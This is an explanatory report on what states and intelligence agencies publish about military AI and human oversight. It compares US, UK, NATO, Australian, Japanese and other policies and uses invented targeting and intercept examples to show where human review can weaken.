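# What states publish about military AI and what they promise on human oversight

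## Military AI, human oversight and the kinds of document states publish

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that would otherwise need trained people, such as spotting vehicles in aerial photographs, searching intercepted calls or drafting plans. The US military fielded a logistics planner of this kind in the 1990s. In April 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to bring machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) into its intelligence work, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Human oversight means any arrangement in which people direct, check or can stop such a system. Many governments have promised it in published texts, which range from laws to a sentence on social media.

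### What the software does

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends or ranks options, such as possible targets, for a person who makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes between describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommending (a target, a weapon or a course of action). A single system may do one or more of these.

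Blanchard and Bruun condense several published military doctrines into a targeting cycle with four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify targets, forces attack, and staff assess the result. Using AI to help set goals is probably still more an aspiration than a practice. In the second phase, software reportedly already builds target lists by flagging people whose daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Other tools could estimate civilian harm by mapping the infrastructure around a target, and one US company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition. During attacks, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen individual reaches a given place. Afterwards, AI can help assess the damage.

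Militaries are attracted to AI mainly because it saves time and labour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, showed that 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSET thinks AI could bring similar gains outside targeting, for instance in resupplying artillery units with ammunition or shortening the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan each day's flights.

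An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that militaries are loosening those limits.

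An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it. Governments have mostly regulated the danger from autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A pledge about autonomous weapons may therefore not apply to most of the software described above.

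### A targeting chain, step by step

Take an invented case. An army is looking for rocket launchers in a farming district, and its software has just flagged a lorry.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor data | Drones film the district and an agency intercepts phone calls; both streams enter one database | Decide where to look and which data the software may use |
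| 2. AI flag | Software marks a lorry under some trees as a probable launcher, with a confidence score of 87%, and ranks it third of 40 | Decide in advance what counts as a target and how high the score must be; switch the tool off |
| 3. Analyst's check | An analyst compares the flag with the raw video and with other reports | Check the flag, and stop the process by rejecting it |
| 4. Harm estimate | Software predicts civilian casualties for a particular bomb | Check the inputs, such as the age of the map of nearby houses; ask for a smaller weapon |
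| 5. Legal advice | A military lawyer considers whether the lorry is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Check the reasoning and advise against the strike |
| 6. Commander's approval | The commander reads the file | Decide: approve, refuse or send it back |
| 7. Strike | An aircrew releases the bomb | Look once more, and abort at any time before release |

The formal decision comes at step 6, but the threshold set at step 2 has already determined which lorries the commander will never see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The person who set the threshold may have been an engineer working months earlier. Blanchard and Bruun observe that these systems can push targeting choices back into design and development.

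The number of flags also affects how much time an analyst can spend on each one. An analyst with 40 flags to review in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If better software produces 400 flags and nobody hires more analysts, that falls to 72 seconds, even though the review chain on paper is the same.

### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for these arrangements come from weapons policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the definitions from Directive 3000.09. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. When the terms are applied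 more widely, "in the loop" means that a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" means that a person watches and can intervene.

The invented chain has people in the loop. If the software instead sent the lorry's coordinates straight to a missile battery and the commander had thirty seconds to object, the commander would be on the loop. Without the commander, the system would be an autonomous weapon. The same equipment can fall into either category. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that settings, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system falls into.

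None of these terms describes how well the person does the job. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can make human review ineffective even when the formal procedure includes it. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly generated tens of thousands of names of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on an investigation by +972 Magazine, in which intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, in many cases confirming only that the target was male. They knew that the system got a certain proportion wrong. This account rests on testimony to journalists and no official record supports it, but the process it describes had a human in the loop at every strike. At 20 seconds each, the analyst in the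 farming district could clear 1,440 flags in a shift.

It is also hard to check an AI system's output when the system is most likely to be wrong. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and Human Rights Watch adds that the operator may see no sign of the failure on the screen. In the ICRC's reading of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict, the people who use a system must still comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

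### Six kinds of text, ranked by force

States can promise to keep the commander at step 6 in any of six kinds of text, and the promise's worth depends heavily on which kind they use. International humanitarian law is not ranked among the six because it binds states whatever they publish, so a state that promises only to obey it takes on no new duty.

| Kind of text | Whom it binds | Who can change it, and how fast | What follows a breach |
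|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The government, including the defence ministry | The legislature, usually over months or years | Court cases, inquiries or loss of funds, if anyone outside learns of the breach |
| Binding internal directive | Forces and officials under the ministry | The minister or a deputy, in weeks or months; faster if urgent | Discipline, and in some cases a military trial |
| Policy | The officials to whom a leader addresses it | That leader or a successor, potentially in a day | Rebuke or dismissal; rarely any remedy for outsiders |
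| Principles | Nobody directly, unless a stronger text adopts them | The ministry, at any time | Criticism |
| Political declaration | The endorsing governments, politically but not legally | Each government for itself, at any time | Complaints from other states |
| Spokesperson's statement | Nobody, though it puts the speaker's credibility at stake | The next speaker | Embarrassment |

Statutes on military AI are few and narrow. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military use. US law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and disclose any waiver of the directive. These provisions require only disclosure, and the Pentagon does not need Congress's permission to change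 the directive.

The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, publishes a timetable for changing its own rules in *DoW Issuances Program* (2026). A substantive change to a directive should take 98 working days, or 120 with an optional extra legal review, while cancelling a directive should take 51. The Pentagon can therefore abolish a safeguard in about half the time it needs to amend it, and the Secretary can ask for either to go faster. The timetable doesn't include the time officials spend on drafting.

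Article 92 of the US military code makes it a crime to violate a lawful general order or regulation, even for someone who did not know about it. But according to the 2015 text of the Department of Defense's explanation of the article, regulations that supply only general guidelines or advice may not be enforceable in this way. A document's wording therefore matters as much as its rank. An officer who ignored "No strike without the commander's written approval" could face trial because it reads as an order, whereas "Commanders should take appropriate care" reads much more like advice.

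Policy is the least orderly category. A US Secretary can set department policy by signing a memorandum, outside the procedure just described. Staff have to follow it in practice, but it is not durable. Presidential policy is no more durable. The US list of prohibited and high-impact national security uses of AI lasted from October 2024 to June 2026.

Principles are short statements of values, and those of different countries look similar. The US Defense Department adopted five in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable), and British and Indian documents contain similar ones. The Belfer Center doubts that the similarity means much, because each government is likely to apply the same words differently. Principles can gain force from a stronger document. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires that AI in the weapons it covers be consistent with the US principles.

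In November 2023, the US State Department issued the main political declaration in this field, on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Human Rights Watch objects that such texts treat "responsibility" only in the abstract and risk obscuring duties that states already have under international law. Some states have pressed for binding language in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but the session that ended in March 2026 left governments sharply divided, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

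Spokespeople often give the plainest promises. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, who was leading the US air campaign against Iran, wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET quotes the sentence at the start of a report on decision support. It is clearer than anything in the US principles, but the post is not an order, and it covers step 6 of the chain but not the analyst's check or the harm estimate.

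### Who reads these texts, and what stays secret

Governments write for several audiences at once, starting with their own forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that the British directive on dependable AI was already circulating inside the ministry by that date, while the public version is dated November. One purpose given in the cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is to "assure our leadership, our staff, Parliament and the public". Staff also receive a different message in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a letter to everyone in the organisation in which senior leaders call for responsible use but warn that Britain will lose its advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries.

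Suppliers need more detail than the public does. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) urge states to publish what they expect of companies, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that firms can design for these requirements from the start. Suppliers may also set their own limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the AI company Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon "full, unrestricted access" to its models, and its chief executive argued that current frontier AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

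Allies read these documents to judge whether they can share data and conduct joint operations with a partner. NATO agreed six principles of its own in 2021. Rivals read the documents for signs of what a state will and will not do in a crisis, though they have the least reason to trust them.

Governments usually withhold the information that would let any of these readers check their claims. Senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Governments seldom publish error rates, and outsiders know of Lavender's mistakes because officers talked to reporters. Armed forces also keep secret their rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, since an enemy who knew them could exploit them. The public cannot read some of the governing texts either. The Pentagon lists classified directives by number, with a title only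 if the title is unclassified, and the public cannot open the Secretary's policy memoranda on its website unless officials clear them for release. These memoranda are the quickest way to change US policy and one of the hardest for outsiders to see. Goussac and Boulanin read the public documents and interviewed procurement officials, but still found it difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments when they buy AI.

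## What defence ministries have published

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. By mid-2022, NATO, Singapore and the United Kingdom had issued similarly worded lists. In 2026, Australia and Japan published AI policies covering their whole defence organisations, and the US Secretary of War signed a strategy that puts speed first.

No legislature passed any of these texts, though Britain and Australia have ordered their staff to follow theirs. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares the early lists and finds that it hardly matters whether a ministry calls its principles "guiding", "ethical" or "responsible". Any date in the last column of the table is when officials or experts last treated the text as current.

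| State or body | Document | Date | Force | Covers decision support? | Still stands in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | Principles; Directive 3000.09 applies them to weapons | Yes, as part of AI in general | Uncertain: in January 2026 the Secretary ordered officials to bring all AI guidance into line with a new strategy |
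| United States | *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* | 2022 | Policy | Yes, as part of AI in general | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| United States | *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* | 9 January 2026 | Policy, in a memorandum from the Secretary | Yes, by name | Yes |
| NATO | Six principles of responsible use | October 2021, revised July 2024 | Political commitment | Yes, as part of AI in general | Current in December 2025 |
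| Singapore | Four "preliminary" guiding principles | 2021 | Principles | Yes, as part of AI in general | Current in May 2025 |
| United Kingdom | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | Policy paper with five principles in an annex | Yes, as part of AI in general | Current in October 2025; officials were planning a refresh that December |
| Australia | *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* | March 2026 | Policy that instructs staff | Yes, by name | Yes |
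| Japan | Defence AI Vision | 27 November 2026 | Policy guideline | Yes, by name | Yes; it revises a basic policy of July 2024 |

### A common vocabulary

The Pentagon consulted AI experts for 15 months before it settled on five principles, according to *US DOD adopts ethical principles for AI* (Bushell-Embling, 2020). "Responsible" means that staff use judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" means that they try to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" systems have methods and data that the relevant staff can understand and audit. "Reliable" systems have well-defined uses and have passed tests for those uses. "Governable" systems allow people to detect a malfunction and switch the system off.

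Under these principles, an investigator should be able to find out which images were used to train the software that flagged a lorry as a rocket launcher in the farming district. Somebody should have tested it on lorries and launchers in that kind of countryside and be able to turn it off if it starts to flag tractors. The principles include no pass mark for the tests and no rule on who runs them. The Pentagon left such matters to its 2022 implementation strategy, which the Department of the Air Force describes as the plan for integrating AI responsibly under the ethical principles.

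NATO's six principles include the five American ones, under slightly different names, and add lawfulness. They give members a shared base, whatever each has published nationally. France's armed forces ministry released a task-force report on AI in 2019, the Netherlands has a defence strategy for data science and AI for 2023 to 2027, and Canada's defence department published an AI strategy in 2024.

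The vocabulary has also spread outside the alliance. Singapore's four principles (responsible, reliable, robust and safe) use the same terms, though Liivoja considers them narrower and clearer because they focus on managing risk. In October 2024, India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy. South Korea is best known for leading the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with the Netherlands. About 60 states supported the declaration from each summit.

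Britain's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) confirms that they were still the basis of policy in October 2025, supported by a more detailed directive, JSP 936. Two months later the ministry's head of AI policy told its ethics advisers that the approach needed refreshing because the technology had changed since 2022 and a Strategic Defence Review had set new priorities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) describe the refresh as a chance to reaffirm the principles. The advisers also wanted the new text to consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI, as well as problems such as automation bias.

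### Washington puts speed first

Five weeks after that meeting, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth went much further with the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum ordering the US military to become an "AI-first" force. The department issued two related memoranda the same day, 9 January, and Hegseth gave a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

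Hegseth set up seven projects, several of which concern the kinds of software used in the targeting chain. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about adversaries into weapons within hours. A third project gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release.

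In the memorandum, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, alongside rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by statute.

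That power matters because almost none of the safeguards described so far are required by statute. If the board waived a test for a decision-support tool, the law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers of Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because the directive does not cover such tools.

Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He said the department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that distorts truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned supplier restrictions of this kind.

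The memorandum does not mention the five principles of 2020, so it neither repeals nor reaffirms them. Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI guidance consistent with his directions. The principles could therefore remain on paper while officials rewrite the guidance that puts them into practice. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully judge the strategy.

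One argument for the new approach is that developers learn sooner how a tool performs if soldiers get it sooner. Hegseth wants developers to collect feedback from operators within days and use it to update the software. Another is that the old model may be worse than the new one awaiting approval. But operators can only report the faults they notice, so an analyst can report a false flag but not a launcher that both the software and the analyst missed. Testing before use is meant to find such missed targets.

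The military departments have followed the Secretary's lead. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* announces plans that align with the January strategy. The US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) reports that in July the acting secretary approved a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", effective immediately.

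### Australia names an accountable officer

Two months after Hegseth's memorandum, the Australian Department of Defence published a more cautious policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). It requires staff to use AI lawfully, follow five principles (accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to mitigate bias and harm) and apply controls in proportion to the possible consequences. The policy applies from the first research on a system until its retirement. It covers the armed forces and two intelligence organisations inside the department, but not the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, which has its own framework.

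The most concrete element is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage. When the capability moves from purchase into service, accountability passes to another officer, and the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first record and communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls. This addresses a difficulty in the lorry example, where an engineer had set the confidence threshold months before the strike. In Australia, an official would have been accountable for the software at that time, and the commander's side should have received a written account of its limits.

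Australia also requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when AI is going into a weapon system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges the country to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) calls the mandatory reviews a meaningful commitment that few states have enacted. It criticises the rest of the policy for including little on how the army, navy and air force will carry out the requirements and no detail on testing. It says the policy "reads more like a statement of intent" than the British and American texts, which came with implementation plans.

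Decision-support software poses a further problem because it changes after purchase. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, reports an unresolved legal debate over whether such software needs a new Article 36 review each time its supplier updates or replaces the model. The new US timetable makes this question pressing if Australian officers use an American tool, because lawyers could finish a review in March and find in May that the tool runs on a different model.

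An article on The Cove imagines an Australian commander in a coalition who has 90 seconds to decide on a target recommended by a partner's AI. The commander asks a legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australian policy provides principles for such decisions, but the article argues that published doctrine does not yet set an operational standard.

### Japan plans for AI it can leave

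Japan's Defence AI Vision is the newest of these texts. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) describes it as a revision of the ministry's basic policy, with stronger language on human responsibility. The ministry wants AI partly because Japan's population is shrinking and ageing. The US and Israeli conflict with Iran also led it to conclude in September that its forces must keep pace with US military decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026).

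*防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account. The Japanese defence ministry's vision for AI covers seven fields: intelligence analysis, command and control, drones and robots, cyber defence, logistics, office work, and a combined field of training and international missions. In intelligence, AI is to sort and cross-check radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted signals, and narrow down what people need to look at. In command and control, it is to organise courses of action and run simulations.

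The ministry is more specific about decision support than the early lists are. It says commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions behind an AI proposal, the information it used, its degree of certainty and its limits. The ministry also accepts that a system's performance can change after purchase, so staff must monitor the system in use, reassess it periodically, check it after updates and be able to restore the previous version.

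Two of the five Japanese principles have no counterpart in the NATO list. One calls for starting from the mission and then adopting and improving AI quickly. The other commits the ministry to maintaining continuous, independent use of the technology and data it needs. The ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a product, and to check that it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. It does not insist on Japanese products. Hegseth has a similar worry about suppliers and wants components the Pentagon can swap, but his memorandum focuses on stopping companies from restricting what the military does with their models.

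The two governments also plan to measure success differently. Japan intends to judge its programme by changes in missions and daily work, such as the quality and speed of decisions, and explicitly not by the number of AI systems it introduces. Hegseth ordered officials to track usage as well as effects on missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Usage alone is a poor guide to quality, because an analyst who approves every flag without looking uses the software at least as much as one who checks each flag.

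The Japanese text does not yet include a budget or deadlines, which the ministry has left to a later plan. A guideline that Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) issued earlier, in June 2025, gives some indication of how it might enforce its principles. The guideline requires research and development of AI-equipped defence systems to comply with the law and be consistent with international discussions on autonomous weapons. The Japan Times criticised the screening process because ministry officials review the ministry's own projects and depend on how much data private companies choose to disclose.

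### Where the same words part company

The main principles appear in nearly every list. A dash in the table means that the list has no separate principle on the subject, though the surrounding text may address it.

| Subject | US (2020) | UK (2022) | NATO | Singapore | Australia (2026) | Japan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | – | – | Lawfulness | – | Separate requirement | Use based on law and rules |
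| Responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | Accountable | Humans hold judgement and responsibility |
| Reliability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliable, robust, safe | Reliable and secure | Safety and reliability |
| Traceability | Traceable | Understanding | Explainability and traceability | – | Explainable | Transparency |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation | – | Bias and harm mitigation | – |
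| Effects on people | – | Human-centricity | – | – | Human-centric | – |

*Lawfulness* is the least controversial entry, since even the states that do not list it accept that their forces must obey the law. Liivoja argues that listing it is useful because it shows that obeying the law is necessary for responsible use but not sufficient. The January 2026 memorandum departs from this view for suppliers. An Australian official could reject a lawful tool because nobody could explain its outputs, but a company bound by the "any lawful use" clause could not forbid the Pentagon to use its model for that reason. The clause restricts only suppliers, so the Pentagon can still set stricter rules for itself, but Hegseth's instructions on removing barriers make that less likely.

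General-purpose AI has made the principle of *reliability* harder to apply. The US principle of 2020 and the Australian policy both tie reliability to well-defined uses. An engineer can test a launcher detector by showing it launchers. But a chatbot available to three million people has no single well-defined use, because one user may ask it to summarise a manual and another to rank targets. To follow the principle, a ministry would have to test each important use separately or forbid the uses it has not tested.

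Commitments to *traceability* vary in strength. Japan promises that staff will be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, but only where this is technically possible and reasonable. Britain uses the word "understanding", which puts more weight on what people know about a system than on records. In the December 2025 discussion, members of the British panel pointed out that several AI systems may each inform a small decision on the way to a large one, a problem that none of the principles resolves. In the farming district, one program flagged the lorry and another estimated civilian casualties. Even if both kept perfect logs, nobody might notice that they relied on the same outdated map. The panel suggested that future doctrine could cover how forces track such combinations and how people have checked them.

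The US government has changed how it uses the word *bias*. In the earlier lists it refers mainly to unintended errors that fall unevenly, as when software trained on one region's vehicles repeatedly mistakes another region's farm lorries for military ones. Australia's duty covers only bias and harm that staff can reasonably anticipate. The 2026 US memorandum is concerned with ideological bias, and orders officials to develop benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" as a main criterion for buying it. A model that gives politically neutral answers could still be bad at distinguishing farm vehicles from military ones.

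Only Britain and Australia have a separate principle on *effects on people*. Liivoja finds that the British version extends well beyond existing law, which requires armed forces to assess certain kinds of harm, such as civilian deaths. Throughout a system's life, British staff must consider its positive and negative effects on everyone from its operators to the targets of military action. The REAIM declaration of 2024 also calls for "human-centric" AI but, as Liivoja observes, does not explain the term.

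### China and Russia write mainly for other states

China and Russia have set out their positions mostly in diplomatic papers. In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military applications of AI to the UN talks on conventional weapons. It calls on states, and major powers in particular, to develop military AI prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage and not to use the technology to pursue hegemony. These demands concern how states should treat one another and give software engineers little guidance on how to test a targeting tool.

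Russia circulated a paper in 2023 on how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. Russia says existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including China, Russia and the United States, endorsed eleven guiding principles on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. The principles affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law continues to apply fully. But as Liivoja points out, they deal with weapons and do not expressly address military AI. The list with the broadest support among rival powers therefore offers little guidance on software that finds or ranks targets for a human commander.

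Neither China nor Russia appears to have published rules on how its officers should test, approve or check decision-support software. Such rules may exist, since armed forces keep many of their instructions secret. But without published rules, outsiders can't compare Chinese or Russian practice with a domestic standard, whereas they can at least ask whether an Australian capability had an Accountable Officer.

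### States without a public policy

Nobody has a reliable count of the states that have published nothing. In June 2026, the *Global Military AI Tracker*, an anonymous website, listed 73 countries with documented military AI activity. It found a strategy or policy for 54 of them and neither for the other 19. The true number of states without either is probably much higher, because the site covers well under half of the UN's 193 members.

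The best evidence on why policies are missing comes from five regional consultations that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated between May and December 2025. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports clear progress since a similar round in 2024. Some states were drafting military AI doctrines, and one had a framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy. Participants mentioned national AI strategies from eight countries: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Some of these are general strategies that might extend to military uses. The report rarely attributes remarks to particular governments, so it can't be used to count the states without policies.

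A common explanation was a lack of money, expertise and digital infrastructure, and some participants worried that cuts in international aid would make help harder to find. Writing a defence AI policy also requires ministries, intelligence agencies and research bodies to agree on a position. Many states regretted lacking this coordination and said its absence kept them from playing a larger part in international discussions.

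Other states may see less need for a separate document. Some cover military AI in a national security strategy or a defence plan. Several participants from Latin America and the Caribbean said their armed forces mainly do work such as disaster relief and building infrastructure, for which a policy on targeting software would be of limited use. Some objected to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity". African participants were especially concerned about armed groups acquiring AI, a danger that principles for a state's own forces do not address.

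Most of the states consulted also expect to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it. They worried that systems trained on foreign data would not suit local conditions, and they wanted sellers to transfer knowledge during and after a sale. A buyer without its own policy must rely heavily on the standards of the exporting country and company. A change in American testing rules could therefore affect armed forces whose governments had no say in it.

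Regional bodies have begun to fill part of the gap. Defence ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a joint statement on AI cooperation in early 2025, and defence ministers from the Americas had a working group on responsible military AI at their conference in October 2024. UNIDIR (2025) notes that the UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 let every member state submit its views, and many participants in the consultations preferred the UN to separate initiatives such as REAIM. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Secretary-General then published a first report on military AI and the Assembly agreed to informal exchanges in 2026. SIPRI judges that much of this discussion is still exploratory.

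## What intelligence agencies have published

US intelligence agencies published ethical principles for AI in July 2020, five months after the Pentagon adopted its own. GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, followed in February 2021 with a long paper on AI ethics. Australian agencies have released shorter statements. The fullest public account of practice in New Zealand is an independent inspector's report from June 2026. None of these texts is legally binding.

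### An intercept summary for a minister

Suppose an agency suspects an arms shipment and intercepts 5,000 phone calls in and around a foreign port in a week. AI software translates the calls, selects 60 that seem relevant and writes half a page about them. The key sentence reads: "Port officials have agreed to load the missiles on Thursday." An analyst approves the text, and a minister relies on it when deciding whether the navy should stop a ship. In the original call, an official said they could load on Thursday if the capital agreed, but the software left out that condition.

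Here the agency is judging what other people intend, and nobody can check an intention by looking again, as an aircrew can with a lorry. If the navy finds no missiles, the summary may have been wrong, or the officials may have changed their plans. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nobody reads the 4,940 calls that the software left out. The officials will probably never learn that software translated their words, so they cannot correct any mistakes.

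This secrecy makes it difficult for agencies to adopt the rules that govern AI in the rest of government. New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, for example, have not signed the country's charter on government algorithms, which commits departments to giving people a way to challenge decisions. Horsley (2026), the country's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, accepts in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* that the charter's wording better suits bodies that do not work covertly. Horsley wrote a classified report on the agencies' AI as well as this public summary.

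### The US principles and framework

The US Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* has six headings: law and integrity, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centred development, security and resilience, and the use of science. The agencies describe the principles as norms for applying existing rules and say that these norms do not change any law, executive order or policy. According to Intelligence Community News' *IC releases AI framework*, the director of national intelligence approved the principles together with a longer framework for staff.

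The principle on human judgement applies "especially" when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. Officials at a foreign port would generally have no US constitutional rights, so the strongest wording does not cover many of the people these agencies watch.

The US *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) consists mostly of questions that staff should answer, and its introduction says it is "not a checklist". A few points read more like orders. For instance, staff must test every system for accuracy before deployment and decide in advance who will maintain it and eventually retire it.

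In the port case, the agency would have to consider who is accountable, whether that person knows it, and what they need to know about the software to judge its reliability. Its records should show which version of the model wrote the summary and which data it used. Staff should also work out how to mark the text as AI output, how somebody can verify it independently, and what to tell a minister who asks, "How do you know this?" An analyst preparing a proper answer would probably go back to the call and find the missing condition.

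The framework also recommends measuring performance with precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that the software selects. If 50 of the 5,000 calls concern the shipment, and the software selects 60 calls, including 45 of those 50, precision is 75% and recall is 90%, but the five relevant calls it misses could include the one in which the capital refuses permission.

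Under the framework, staff are to reduce only "undesired" bias, such as errors that undermine an analysis or harm individuals, much as the Pentagon's principles cover only unintended bias. Some bias is intended, because intelligence agencies deliberately design their models to concentrate on foreign targets and to limit what they collect about Americans. The framework also acknowledges that the accountable person may bring their own biases to the review. An analyst who already suspects a shipment, for example, is less likely to question a summary that confirms that suspicion.

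### The US texts since June 2026

The White House replaced its policy on AI in national security on 5 June 2026 without naming the 2020 principles or framework. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25, the October 2024 memorandum, and "associated guidance". The list of restricted uses that accompanied NSM-25 included a rule on intelligence reports drawn solely from AI. The 2020 texts are four years older than NSM-25, so they hardly count as guidance associated with it. However, President Trump also gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and told intelligence agencies to update their own policies afterwards. An agency could replace the 2020 texts in such an update without announcing it.

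NSPM-11 also places accountability higher up than the framework, which directs staff to identify an accountable person for each system. The memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies responsible for protecting civil liberties "at every level of command". An agency can do both, but a minister who doubts a summary of intercepts needs the name of someone who has read them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights and refers only to American citizens, although US protections also cover noncitizens.

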